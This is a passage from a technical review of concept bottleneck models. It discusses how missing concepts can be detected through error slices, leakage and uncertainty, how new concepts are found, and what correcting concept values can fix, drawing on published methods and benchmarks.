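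De Santis and colleagues present the result as an advantage, since several experts "compensate for incomplete concepts". This helps prediction, but it hides the gap from someone looking for missing concepts, because a model that was visibly wrong about a quarter of the photographs now gives correct answers with simple rules. The researchers acknowledge that the selector is a black box and that users cannot see why it chose a particular expert.

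A gain from a second rule doesn't prove that a concept is missing either. On CUB with all 112 concepts, a second unconstrained rule adds 5.1 points even though the usual species-level values already distinguish every species, so the selector is probably compensating for concept values the model mispredicted.

Another of their datasets shows how closely the two remedies are related. Each image contains two handwritten digits with an arithmetic sign between them, and the task is to give the result using the two digits as concepts. With four experts, the symbolic version found formulas for the product, the quotient, the sum and, less exactly, the difference. One can say either that the images need four rules or that the list of concepts lacks the sign. Both remedies could give the same predictions, but a user could read and correct a concept called "sign", whereas the selector's choice has no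 name.

To check whether a selector has taken the place of a concept, an analyst can train a small decision tree to predict the selector's choices from the annotated concept values. If the tree predicts them well, as it would for the crest and the white throat, the groups need different rules, and the tree describes when each applies. If it doesn't, the choices depend on something missing from the concept list, and the samples to compare are those that have the same concept values but were sent to different experts.

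The model has no residual and no option to decline, so it flags no samples as unexplained. A user could add a rough flag by running every expert on a photograph's concept values and checking whether their answers differ. If they do, the concepts alone don't determine the prediction, which also depends on the expert that the selector picks from the image. This would flag too many photographs, because an expert may give meaningless answers for combinations of values that the selector never sends to it.

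### Concept Flow Models

*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) divides the classes instead of the samples. The model is a tree in which each branching point has its own short list of concepts. For ten kinds of everyday object, the first branching point might separate animals from vehicles, and a later one might separate cats from dogs and horses.

They build the tree with CLIP, a model that converts images and phrases into comparable vectors. Classes with similar average image vectors go on the same branch. A language model proposes concepts for each class, and a regression selects the most useful ones for each branching point. At a branching point v, the model measures how closely the image matches each of the local concepts, weights these scores, and converts them into probabilities for the branches. The probability of a class is the product along its path, multiplied by a learned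 correction:

p(class | x) ∝ Π p(v → next branch | x) × correction for the class

Wang and Paschke compared the tree with flat models, which use all concepts at once, on five image datasets. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the tree was 91.6% accurate with about 7 concepts per class, while the flat model LaBo was 90.9% accurate with about 58. On CUB, the tree reached 65.7% with 109 concepts and LaBo reached 65.1% with 358. A classifier trained directly on the CLIP vectors reached 94.6% on CIFAR-10 and 71.7% on CUB.

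They also replaced the concepts with random dictionary phrases. With 60 such phrases, a flat model still classified 89.2% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, only about two points below its accuracy with real concepts. The phrases are unrelated to the task, but 60 similarity scores retain enough of the image vector to identify the class. The tree reached 76.5% with random phrases, so it relies more on what the concepts mean, but that is still far above the 10% expected from guessing. A correct answer from the tree therefore doesn't guarantee that the concepts on its path explain it. In one example, the model correctly identified a belted kingfisher partly from "orange streaks" that were not in the photograph.

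Concept Flow Models do not flag unexplained samples either. All images assigned to a class follow the same path, so the model cannot treat a difficult photograph of a cat differently from an easy one. The models can still help locate branching points with weak concepts. When Wang and Paschke let the branching points use the full CLIP vectors instead of concept scores, accuracy rose from 92.3% to 94.7% on CIFAR-10, from 65.8% to 72.1% on CUB and from 85.4% to 93.7% on UCF-101, a dataset of human actions. Both versions used the same tree, so these gaps measure the accuracy lost by relying on the concepts. Repeating the comparison at each branching point would show which sets of classes the concepts there fail to tell apart.

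## Do groups with many errors show where concepts are missing?

In the 200-sample example, a hard CBM that answers Q whenever c is absent makes 50 errors, all in the one group that lacks a concept. Its error rate is 50% in that group and 25% overall, so an analyst could find the group just by looking for errors. But inferring a missing concept from a group with many errors is much less certain.

A group of samples on which a model makes many errors is called an *error slice*. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, define it by two conditions. The model's average loss in the slice must exceed its average loss on all samples by more than a set margin, and the samples must be as coherent as possible, so that a person can see what they have in common. Without the second condition, the set of all misclassified samples would count as a slice. The search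 uses validation data because a network may fit its training data almost perfectly, leaving few errors to study.

### Cluster first or name first

In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) distinguish two kinds of method. "Slice-then-tag" methods cluster errors with similar internal representations, then look for a description of each cluster. The samples in a cluster may have nothing in common that a person would recognise, and automatic descriptions can be nonsense, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal". "Tag-then-slice" methods start with a list of attributes, label every sample with them, and search the combinations for high error rates. Every group then has a description, but the search can only find groups that the listed attributes describe. The number of combinations also grows quickly, and twenty yes-or-no attributes already allow 9,120 groups defined by three attributes each.

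Yu and colleagues' method clusters the samples first. It links each sample to its nearest neighbours in the representations of a pretrained network, then gives every sample a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to maximise the weighted losses plus a bonus for links between selected samples. The method needs no attributes, but a person has to work out what the selected images share. In one example, a hair-colour classifier was right about 76.4% of all blond people but only 33.8% of the selected group, or slice, and the faces that Yu and colleagues show from this slice are all male. On a benchmark of 886 trained models with known error slices, the method recovered the slices better than three older methods. The benchmark's slices come from misleading correlations, rare groups and wrong labels, and its models have no concept stage, so coherent groups of errors can arise without any gap in a concept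 list.

HiBug2 instead starts by having a multimodal language model propose attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, and label every image with them. It then searches combinations by adding one attribute at a time, and drops any with fewer than ten images, since adding attributes can't make a group larger. Chen and colleagues call a group an error slice if the performance of the model being tested is more than 0.2 lower on that group than overall. On photographs of five kinds of bear, they found 1,086 error slices for one classifier and 384 for another. Some of these are probably due to chance, since a classifier that was right 78% of the time on every kind of photograph would still fall that far below its average on about one in twenty random groups of ten.

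### CB-SLICE

Both methods analyze a model from outside. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the concept values inside a CBM to form and describe the slices. It takes a trained CBM and a validation set with concept annotations, and keeps only the samples that the model got wrong. The method has three steps.

*Choosing concepts.* For each misclassified sample and each concept, the method calculates how much the answer would change if someone fixed the concept's value:

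T = (1 − ĉ) × D(answer with c = 0, current answer) + ĉ × D(answer with c = 1, current answer)

Here ĉ is the predicted probability of the concept, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The method averages T over the errors in each true class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class.

The score T does not use the annotations, so it measures how much a concept influences the prediction and how uncertain the network is about it, not whether the concept's value is wrong. Konforti and colleagues train the label predictor on hard concepts, which are rounded to 0 or 1, to limit leakage. If ĉ is 0.9, the model has already rounded it to 1, so fixing it at 1 changes nothing and T is 0.1 times the effect of flipping the concept. If ĉ is 0.99, T is 0.01 times that effect. A concept that the network gets confidently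 wrong therefore scores low, even if it caused the error.

To form slices, the method first converts each remaining probability p into a logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1. It then fits a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters. Two additional terms in the training loss favor clusters from which a simple classifier can predict both the true concept values and the model's predictions of them. Samples in the same slice therefore tend to look alike and share concept errors, such as a 3 that the model reads as a 2.

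The method describes each slice with keywords. To find them, it changes one concept at a time and measures how much a sample's probability of belonging to the slice changes. The five concepts with the largest effect become the keywords, each marked as present or absent and as correctly or wrongly predicted. The method ranks slices higher if their samples receive the same wrong answer and lie close together, and lower if they are very small, so users can start with the top-ranked slices.

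### How well it recovers known groups

Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets where they knew which groups caused trouble:

- Waterbirds shows landbirds and waterbirds, mostly on matching backgrounds. The difficult groups are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.
- CelebA contains faces, and the task is to predict the person's sex from 39 other attributes. Blond men are one difficult group. The other is a group of women, which the text defines by heavy make-up, although the accuracy table shows the low scores among women without lipstick.
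- MetaShift contains cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. The difficult groups are cats outdoors and dogs indoors.
- MNIST-Sum shows two handwritten digits from 0 to 3, and the task is to add them. Konforti and colleagues made the pair (2,2) rare and coloured 90% of the (1,1) pairs red. The difficult groups are (2,2) and the (1,1) pairs that are not red.

The table gives two scores for sequentially trained CBMs. The first is precision@10, the share of the ten most typical samples in a slice that belong to the known group. The second is the share of the whole slice that belongs to that group. Domino clusters samples by their CLIP vectors and the model's errors, and GEORGE clusters the model's internal representations within each class.

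| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.25 |
| CelebA | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.55 / 0.51 |
| MetaShift | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.49 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.44 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.50 / 0.56 |

Two other baselines, Spotlight and k-means clustering, never scored above 0.21 on these models.

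Part of CB-SLICE's lead comes from working only with errors, as Konforti and colleagues also suggest. On Waterbirds, the two difficult groups make up about 5% of the validation photographs but, judging by the published accuracies, about 44% of the errors. Sorting the errors into landbirds and waterbirds would give one slice that is about 91% landbirds on water and another that is about 27% waterbirds on land. These average 0.59, far above the baselines and not far below CB-SLICE's 0.70. CB-SLICE also formed 7 to 16 slices per dataset, while Domino and GEORGE formed 2 to 6. Both scores use the best match for each known group, so a method with more slices has more chances of a good match.

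The scores also do not measure how well the method finds missing concepts. In MNIST-Sum, the annotated digits determine the sum, and in Waterbirds, the species-level concepts determine the species and therefore the class. CB-SLICE found its clearest error slices in MNIST-Sum, where no concept was missing. Konforti and colleagues list complete and faithful concept annotations among the method's requirements and expect it to do worse without them.

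The method could still form a useful slice if the concept list is incomplete. The logits may reflect a feature that no concept describes. For example, the streaks lowered the value of "yellow breast", which could group the streaked birds together. However, the method takes its keywords from the existing list, so the description could include "yellow breast" but not "streaks".

### The rest of the slice

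A slice made only of errors has an error rate of 100%, whatever its description, so the useful error rate is the one among all samples that fit the description, including those the model got right. The sequential CBM gets 18% of landbirds on water wrong, compared with about 3% of samples overall, so this slice describes a real weakness.

Many slices fail this check. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) repeats a warning from Johnson and colleagues (2023) that models which do badly on a discovered slice often do not do badly on the complete slice. An analyst who annotates a new concept for such a slice may be responding to a few errors that happen to look alike.

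Yang and colleagues built SemSlicer, a tool that can complete a slice. A user describes a group in words, such as comments related to Muslims, and a language model labels each text in the dataset as belonging to the group or not. The user can then test whether the accuracy of the model being evaluated is significantly lower in that group than overall. In a trial with 26 groups that people had already labelled, accuracy was significantly below average in seven. SemSlicer identified all seven and raised one false alarm, although its labels were far from perfect. Completing a slice is easier still when concepts are annotated, because an analyst can select all samples with the same values.

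The completed slice is also the right place to look for a missing concept. In the 200-sample example, the errors are all R, and "c absent" describes them correctly but only shows where a concept is missing. The missing concept is whatever separates the 50 errors from the 50 samples of Q that the model got right, so an analyst needs to compare the two groups to find it.

### Errors and sufficiency are different things

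A group can have many errors or few, and its concepts can be sufficient or not. All four combinations occur:

| | Concepts sufficient | Concepts insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Many errors | The model misreads a concept or has not learned the rule: (2,2) in MNIST-Sum | The model has to guess: a hard CBM on the samples with c = 0 |
| Few errors | The concepts can explain the answers | The model uses other information, or one answer is far more common than the rest |

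In the top left cell, CB-SLICE helps separate two causes. One MNIST-Sum slice contains images in which the CBM reads the right-hand 3 as a 2 and gives 5 instead of 6. The keywords are wrong, so the fault is in the concept predictor. In another slice, the model reads both digits of (2,2) correctly but still answers 5 instead of 4. This second slice, from Konforti and colleagues' own results, contradicts their starting assumption that systematic errors in a CBM must come from its concept predictions.

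They attribute such slices to rare combinations of concepts, which is convincing for (2,2). The CBM saw only 25 training images of that pair, compared with 250 of most other pairs, and got every validation image of it wrong. Its single-layer label predictor was sufficient for the task, because it could give each possible sum s the score 2s(d₁ + d₂) − s², where d₁ and d₂ are the digits, and the correct sum would always have the highest score. More images of (2,2) would probably have fixed the problem, while a new concept would have added no information.

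A missing concept produces the same pattern of correct keywords and wrong answers. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst can collect all samples with the same annotated concept values and count their distinct true answers. Every image of (2,2) has the sum 4, so the concepts are sufficient for that group. The samples with c = 0 have two different answers, which shows that the concepts are insufficient there. The check has to cover all the annotated concepts, not just the five keywords. It fails with species-level annotations because they always give one answer.

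In CelebA, the low accuracy on blond men could come from too few examples or from a missing concept. Konforti and colleagues attribute the errors to the rarity of blond men, and only about 6% of the blond people in the training data are men. But blond hair does not determine sex, so the model has to use the other 38 attributes to tell these men from blond women. If those attributes separate the two groups, the model needs more examples, and if they don't, it needs another concept.

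No method that starts from errors can find the groups in the bottom right cell. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a soft CBM whose concepts were the signs of only two of three numbers. It was almost always right, because its concept values leaked information about the third. De Santis and colleagues gave a model with nine animal concepts a second linear rule, which removed most of its errors but left the concepts as incomplete as before.

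A group can also have few errors because one answer dominates. If 95 of 100 birds with the same concept values belong to Q and five to R, a model that always answers Q is wrong on 5% of them. That may well be below its average error rate, even though the five R birds cannot be distinguished from the others by their concept values.

### Searching for uncertainty instead of errors

A method from database research searches for groups that an explanation does not cover, without using a model's errors at all. Youngmann, Salimi and colleagues (2022), in *On Explaining Confounding Bias*, study queries such as the average salary of software developers in each country. Their system looks for attributes that account for the differences between countries, and in this case it found the Human Development Index and the Gini index of income inequality. Its score for an explanation E is

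I(O; T | C, E)

where O is the outcome (salary), T is the grouping (country) and C is the part of the data under study. The score measures how much a developer's country still reveals about salary once E is known. A score of zero means that E accounts for the whole connection.

An explanation can have a good score overall and still fail in one part of the data. For example, European countries have similar development indices, so the index explains little of the difference between their salaries. To find such groups, the search starts with all groups defined by one attribute value, such as "continent = Europe", and examines the largest first. If a group's score is above a threshold, the search returns it. Otherwise, it divides the group by adding another attribute value. The search stops when it has returned the requested number of groups, which took 4.4 seconds on average.

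For the salary query, the five largest unexplained groups were developers in Europe, Asia, North America, countries that use the euro, and Africa. The published sizes must contain an error, because the four continents add up to 64,461 developers in a dataset of 47,623. One weakness of the search is that it returns both Europe and the countries that use the euro, most of which are in Europe, because different attributes define the two groups.

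The same search could look for missing concepts if it scored groups by H(y | c), the uncertainty about the true answer that remains once the concepts are known. In the 200-sample example, with a threshold of 0.6 bits, it would return the group with c = 0, which scores 1 bit, but not the group with c = 1. The score depends only on annotations and true answers, so it would not be affected by leakage, which can hide a group, or by a poor concept predictor, which can create a false one. The search could also define groups by attributes that are not concepts, such as the season or the camera, which might reveal a gap that no listed concept describes.

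The change would also make the score harder to estimate. Youngmann and colleagues limit explanations to five attributes, and theirs never needed more than three. A bird dataset has 112 concepts, which produce too many combinations of values to count the answers within each one. An analyst could instead train a classifier on the annotated concepts and use its probabilities, as Makonnen and colleagues do to estimate leakage, averaging over new samples in each group. The estimation errors would be largest in small groups.

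H(y | c) also has no counterpart to the country. If someone had assigned Q and R by tossing a coin, the group with c = 0 would still score 1 bit, although no concept could help. I(y; b | c), where b is the answer of a black-box model, is a closer match to the original score. It measures how much information b adds about the true answer once the concepts are known, so it would be zero for the coin tosses, apart from estimation error. It would also be zero if the black box had failed to learn a visible distinction, so a low value alone does not show that a group's labels are random.

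## When does annotating more concepts close the gap?

In the 200-sample example, the concept c leaves 100 samples undecided between Q and R. Suppose someone compares these samples and finds a property, d, that every Q has and every R lacks. Labelling d in all 200 samples removes the remaining uncertainty, so H(y | c, d) is 0 bits. But c already identifies the 100 samples of P, so labelling d only in the undecided samples has the same effect with half as many labels.

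Annotating only the affected group reduces the labelling more when the group is small. Ragkousis and Parbhoo could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers with hard concepts. If CUB's photographs are spread evenly over its species, these two have about 120 in total, and recording head colour in those alone would take about 1% of the labels needed for the whole dataset. Correcting the values of existing concepts is no substitute for adding the missing one, as *Measuring What Matters* found with images of robots when the concept list lacked foot shape.

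### What the new concept has to satisfy

Annotating more concepts can close the gap only if annotators can see the property in the input. More labelling will not help with the biopsies if the treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, because the image does not show this.

The concept predictor must also be able to learn the property. If it predicts d correctly for 80% of the undecided samples, with errors equally common for Q and R, accuracy in the group rises from 50% to 80%, but the predicted values remove only 0.28 bits of uncertainty, while the annotations removed the full 1 bit.

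Finally, d must have a meaningful value wherever the model uses it. A decision tree can test d only after it has found that c is absent, so samples of P do not need a value. A linear label predictor uses every concept for every sample, so it needs d for P as well. Even with the tree, a sample of P can end up among the undecided samples if the network predicts c incorrectly. The tree then uses the network's prediction of d, although the network was trained to predict d without any samples of P.

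Labelling only the group also has a less obvious drawback. Within the group, the labels for d are identical to the labels for Q and R, so a network trained on them may learn the class instead of the property, using the background or anything else that differs between the two classes. Its "red head" output would then indicate the species, not the head colour. To prevent this, annotators can also label some photographs from outside the group, including other species with and without red heads. If the network fails on those, it has not learned the concept. This adds some labelling work, but without it, high accuracy in the group is weak evidence that the explanation is true.

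### Leakage on CUB as the list grows

In 2024, Ragkousis and Parbhoo tested how the length of the concept list affects leakage. They added the CUB concepts in groups, such as all the wing colours together, and grew a new mixed tree each time. The total information gain from the leaky splits fell as the list grew. With few concepts, the hard tree was small and more of its leaves had sub-trees.

Much of this fall is due to CUB's species-level labels. With all 112 concepts, the hard tree can separate every species. Soft values then have no uncertainty left to reduce, so the measured leakage must be zero, even if many of the concepts are not visible in the photographs.

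The experiment also added concepts for the whole dataset rather than for a particular leaf. It supports the general claim that missing concepts cause leakage, but it does not show that a leaky split helps an analyst find the right concept. A more direct test would restore the removed concepts one at a time and check which ones make the woodpeckers' leaky split disappear.

A longer concept list can also help a model improve when a user corrects its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga found that some leaky models did not improve after such corrections on a shortened CUB list. The same models did improve with all 112 concepts, though less than a model without leakage.

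### Splitting a concept that is too coarse

If the list records only whether a bird's breast is light or dark, it cannot separate a white breast from a yellow one. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, look for finer concepts inside a coarse one without asking anyone for more labels. They start from a *concept embedding model* (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single probability:

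concept vector = p × vector for "present" + (1 − p) × vector for "absent"

Here p is the predicted probability of the concept. The network computes both vectors from the image, so the vector for "light breast" can differ between white and yellow breasts even though the annotation is the same.

Their method, *concept splitting*, divides the training samples by whether the model predicts that the concept is present. It then trains a *sparse autoencoder* on each group, a network that represents each vector with a few active features from a large dictionary. Each feature becomes a possible sub-concept, which a person can interpret by looking at the images that activate it most. A new model, the hierarchical concept embedding model (HiCEM), then learns the coarse concepts and the selected sub-concepts together.

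To test this, Hill and colleagues built PseudoKitchens, a set of 12,000 computer-generated kitchen scenes in which a model must identify one of ten recipes from the ingredients. They gave the first model coarse concepts such as "contains fruit" and withheld the individual fruits, vegetables and kinds of pasta. The sub-concepts that matched withheld ingredients predicted them with an average AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.75 for a HiCEM trained without the new labels.

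Splitting can find finer concepts in the kitchens, but those concepts have little room to close a gap there. Each of the ten recipes already has a different combination of coarse concepts, so the finer ones can help only when some ingredients are hidden. Accuracy was 66% before splitting and 65% after, and a black-box model reached only 67%.

Another of their datasets has a real gap. Each image contains two digits from 0 to 6, and the task is to add them, but the concepts record only whether each digit is greater than 3. If all digits are equally common, the best rule based on the true concept values is right about 27% of the time. The ordinary CBM reached 23%, while the CEM reached 92% because its vectors also contained information about the digits. After splitting, the HiCEM was still at 92%. So splitting labelled information that the CEM was already using, which helps with explanation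 but does not change the accuracy. The evidence that the labels are right is again the AUC, which was 0.93 for the sub-concepts that matched individual digits.

These AUC values describe only the successful matches. Hill and colleagues had a list of withheld concepts and paired each with the sub-concept that fitted it best, if the AUC was above 0.7. They did not score the unmatched sub-concepts or use them in the final model. Someone looking for an unknown concept has no such list, and each autoencoder's dictionary has 12,288 features.

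ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, had no withheld concepts to test against, so a user study with 20 people assessed the sub-concepts instead. A program named each sub-concept by choosing from 20,000 common words. Participants accepted the name as an example of the coarse concept, or as the same thing, in 67.9% of cases, compared with 4.0% for random words. They agreed that an image showed the named sub-concept in 54.8% of cases and disagreed in 38.7%. For random images, they agreed in 0.9% of cases. The method clearly does better than chance, but a person would have to check its labels before using them in an explanation.

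Concept splitting can be applied to a single concept, and a leaky split in the mixed CBM can suggest which one. It is harder to target a group of samples, because the method divides the concept across all the samples that have it and ignores the answers, so the sub-concepts may not distinguish Q from R. An analyst could rank the sub-concepts by their information gain within the leaf, but that means searching thousands of candidates with very few samples. Even if 12,288 features were random coin tosses, the best of them would sort about 70 of 100 samples correctly, so any candidate found this way has to be tested on new samples.

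Hill and colleagues also tried clustering the vectors, which produces a few mutually exclusive sub-concepts. This might suit a small group better. On CUB, clustering scored 0.90 and the autoencoder scored 0.85, although they used a different rule to match the clusters to withheld concepts.

### Adding concepts where a teacher is still unexplained

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, choose concepts by comparing a small concept model, the student, with a black-box model, the teacher. The candidates come from a sparse autoencoder trained on general data, so at first they have no names. After choosing a first concept, the method repeats these steps:

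1. Fit the teacher's outputs as closely as possible with a weighted sum of the concepts chosen so far. Call what is left over R, with one row per sample and one column per class.
2. Select the samples with the largest leftovers.
3. In those samples, find the regions of the image that influence the teacher but not the student.
4. Make a shortlist of concepts that are strongly active in those regions in several samples.
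5. Score each concept on the shortlist over the whole dataset, add the best one and retrain the student.

The score for concept j is

score = ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖

where cⱼ lists how active the concept is in each sample. The top of the fraction is large if the concept tends to be active where the current concepts miss the teacher's output in the same direction. The bottom stops a concept from winning just because it is active often or strongly.

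The search ends when the student is almost as accurate as the teacher, when further concepts stop helping, or when no useful candidates remain. On a dataset of ten everyday classes, the eleventh round added a concept for toothed chains, which helped the student recognize chainsaws, and the fifteenth added one for small spheres, which helped it recognize golf balls. Across six image datasets, the method used 145 concepts on average, and the student came within 0.4 percentage points of the teacher's accuracy. Skin lesions were the hardest case, and the student needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its final accuracy on them.

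Stammer and colleagues also measured how much it helps to search for concepts where the student fails. Without steps 2 to 4, the search needed about 191 concepts and ended 1.3 points below the teacher. Restricting the candidates to the overlooked regions, before any filtering of the shortlist, reduced the number of concepts to about 166 and the gap to 0.9 points. This is some of the best evidence that a targeted search for concepts is more efficient than a general one, although the targets change every round and are not fixed groups.

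To aim the method at one group, an analyst would have to change the scoring as well as the choice of samples. In the 200-sample example, suppose that the teacher always gives the correct class a probability of 1, and that c is already on the list. The leftovers are then zero for P. Three possible concepts would score as follows:

| Where the concept is present | Score on all 200 samples | Score on the 100 undecided samples |
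|---|---|---|
| All of Q, nowhere else | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| All of Q and all of P | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| 40 of Q and 10 of R, none of P | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The concept in the second row separates Q from R perfectly, but it scores lower on the full dataset than the imperfect concept in the third row because it is also common in P. Scoring concepts on the undecided samples alone removes this penalty.

The method also has limits that targeting would not remove. It can't find a concept that is absent from its pool, and it scores concepts by how well they explain the teacher, not by whether they are correct. If the teacher distinguishes Q from R by the background, the best-scoring concept may describe the background. An automated process names the concepts after the search. Stammer and colleagues have not yet tested how accurate the names are, and they recommend that a person check them.

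### Offering a person several candidates

A concept can separate Q from R and still mean nothing to an expert. Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore generate several alternatives and let the expert choose. Their method draws many models that fit the data plausibly, each with its own concepts, and discards those with low accuracy. Many of the remaining models are nearly identical, so the method starts with one and keeps adding the one that differs most from those already selected.

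One test used artificial data with six clusters of points arranged in a hexagon. Fifteen straight lines can serve as concepts, and seven combinations of them classify the points correctly. Among 20 proposals, the best versions of the method found six of the seven combinations, while selecting proposals by clustering found only one. Another test used hospital measurements of five vital signs, and the task was to detect when at least two were outside their safe range. The method found four of the five underlying concepts and missed blood pressure.

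This approach suits a located group well because an expert can keep the concepts already chosen and ask for others that complete them. An analyst could keep the existing list and run the search only on the undecided samples. On the hexagon, the method found both possible completions of any given concept. It did worse on the hospital data, where, given breathing rate, it found only one or two of the remaining four concepts.

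Brown and colleagues used very simple models with a handful of inputs, and sampling many image networks in the same way would take far more computation. No experts took part in the tests. A proposal counted as correct if it matched a known concept closely enough, so the study does not show whether people would recognise the right one.

### How many concepts people can use

Each new concept also makes the list longer. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of how 125 online participants coped with longer lists. The researchers showed participants photographs with a list of concepts and asked which concepts were present. These selections determined a score for each of four possible classes, and the researchers checked whether the highest-scoring class matched the model's prediction. A comparison group saw example images instead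 of concepts and guessed the model's prediction directly.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's answer predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

The participants missed more concepts as the list grew, and the longer lists did not help them predict the model's answer. When they could choose between 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, and saw how often each length explained the model correctly, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a maximum of 32, though they note that developers looking for faults might accept longer explanations than these participants did.

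The limit applies to the concepts one person has to read at a time, not to the full list. In a decision tree, a concept added for woodpeckers appears only on their path, so the explanations for gulls stay as short as before. Sui and colleagues likewise needed far fewer concepts for a single bird species than for all of them together. Their method searches first among concepts that matter for the answer and are hard to reconstruct from the others. The same rule could help an analyst choose between candidate concepts for a group, since a concept that follows from the existing ones adds little.

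Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many concepts are harder for a network to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. They measured this with average precision, which is high when a predictor ranks images that show a given concept or class above images that don't. For CUB, the median was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. For a large set of everyday scenes, it was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scene types. Bathrooms, for example, were easier to recognise than toilets, showers or bathtubs.

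The very low figure for bird concepts is partly due to how it was calculated. To compare concepts with species, the researchers adjusted the scores as if each concept occurred in only one of 200 images. Under that assumption, if a predictor found 90% of red heads and raised a false alarm on 5% of the other birds, only about 8% of its detections would be correct. The comparison still matters for a new concept, because a network that can recognise the woodpecker's species more easily than its red head may infer the head from the species. It would then be wrong to explain the species prediction by the red head.

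### Whether people notice an imprecise concept

Experts who judge candidate concepts need to distinguish concepts that leave out irrelevant details from concepts that are wrong. Müller tested this in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025) with 33 participants and a simulated AI system that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. The system explained each decision by showing parts of similar images. For a picture of children playing football beside the tracks, a precise concept would show other children playing football beside tracks. A more general concept would show different activities beside tracks, leaving out a detail that hardly affects the danger. Other concepts consistently showed the wrong activity, or showed the right activity in varying positions relative to the tracks.

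Participants rated the general concepts lower than the precise ones and about the same as concepts with the wrong activity, but they were very sensitive to errors in a person's position relative to the tracks. Müller had expected the general concepts to be rated as highly as the precise ones, because the general concepts capture what makes the scene dangerous.

This suggests that people can tell when a concept is too vague about a feature they know to be important. In a group that lacks a concept, the important feature may still be unknown. Experts could then rate a needlessly specific concept above a broader one that separates Q from R equally well. It is safer to ask experts whether they can recognise the property in a photograph, and to measure on newly labelled samples whether it separates the classes.

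## What can correcting concept values fix, and what can it not?

A user who can't add a concept can still correct the values of those already on the list. In this intervention, the user replaces any predicted value that doesn't match the photograph, and the label predictor recomputes the answer with all other values unchanged.

The form of the replacement depends on the model. In an ordinary CBM, the user might change the probability of "yellow breast" from 0.2 to 1. Some CBMs pass on unbounded raw scores, for which Espinosa Zarlenga uses +5 if the concept is present and −5 if it is absent. In a CEM, the user swaps in the concept's vector for "present" or "absent". In most experiments, researchers copy the annotated values into the model instead of having people correct them, so a "correct" value is one that agrees with the annotation.

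### A wrong value and a missing concept

In the 200-sample example, c identifies P but cannot separate Q from R, and a hard CBM predicts Q whenever c is absent. If the concept predictor misses c in a sample of P, the model therefore predicts Q. When the user sets c to 1, the prediction changes to P.

For a sample of R, the concept predictor correctly finds that c is absent, but the model answers Q. The user has nothing to correct. Changing c anyway would give P, so no value of c leads to R.

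If the concept predictor gets c wrong in 10 samples of P, 5 of Q and 5 of R, the model classifies 135 of the 200 samples correctly, or 67.5%. Correcting all 20 values raises this to 150 samples, or 75%. Further checking would not improve accuracy, because 75% is the most that the true values of c allow.

### Robots with unfamiliar feet

*Measuring What Matters* tests this limit with cartoon robots that a model has to classify as Glorps or Drents. The researchers wrote the labeling rule, which gives each robot a score that starts at −16.5. A closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears each add 6 points, and pointy feet add 8. Knees subtract 3 and elbows subtract 2. Robots with positive scores are nearly always Glorps, and the rest are nearly always Drents.

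Feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat. The training robots have only six of these shapes, while the 10,000 test robots have all ten in equal proportion, so 40% of the test robots have foot shapes that don't appear in training.

The researchers trained one CBM on seven concepts, including whether the feet are pointy. They trained another on a list that annotators might write after seeing the training robots, which replaces "pointy feet" with six concepts, one for each familiar foot shape. When a robot has unfamiliar feet, all six are absent, so no concept on the list shows whether its feet are pointy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after correcting every concept, next to the highest percentage that the true concept values allow. These limits follow from the published rule if all combinations of body parts are equally common.

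| Concept list | Familiar feet | Limit | Unfamiliar feet | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes "pointy feet" | 93 | 93 | 91 | 93 |
| Six familiar foot shapes instead | 92 | 93 | 77 | 77 |

On unfamiliar feet, the second model reaches its limit of 77%, so better corrections could not have helped. The list with "pointy feet" is also incomplete because it omits elbows. If the list included every body part, the limit would be 99%.

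A black-box model classified 88% of all test robots correctly. With "pointy feet" on the list, corrections raised the CBM's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%, about four points above the black box. With the six foot shapes, they raised it from 77.6% to 85.7%, about two points below the black box. The corrected models have an advantage in this comparison, because the corrections supply information that the black box probably couldn't get from the images. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and the concept predictor detects knees in them no better than chance.

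Three other architectures, which pass image information to the label predictor along with the concepts, also failed to beat the black box with the six foot shapes. One of them was a CEM. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet predicted from the CEM's vectors whether the feet were pointy with 99% accuracy, while probes trained on familiar feet were between 30% and 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The CEM's vectors therefore contained the missing concept, but in a form that a label predictor trained on familiar feet could hardly use.

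### Experts who make mistakes

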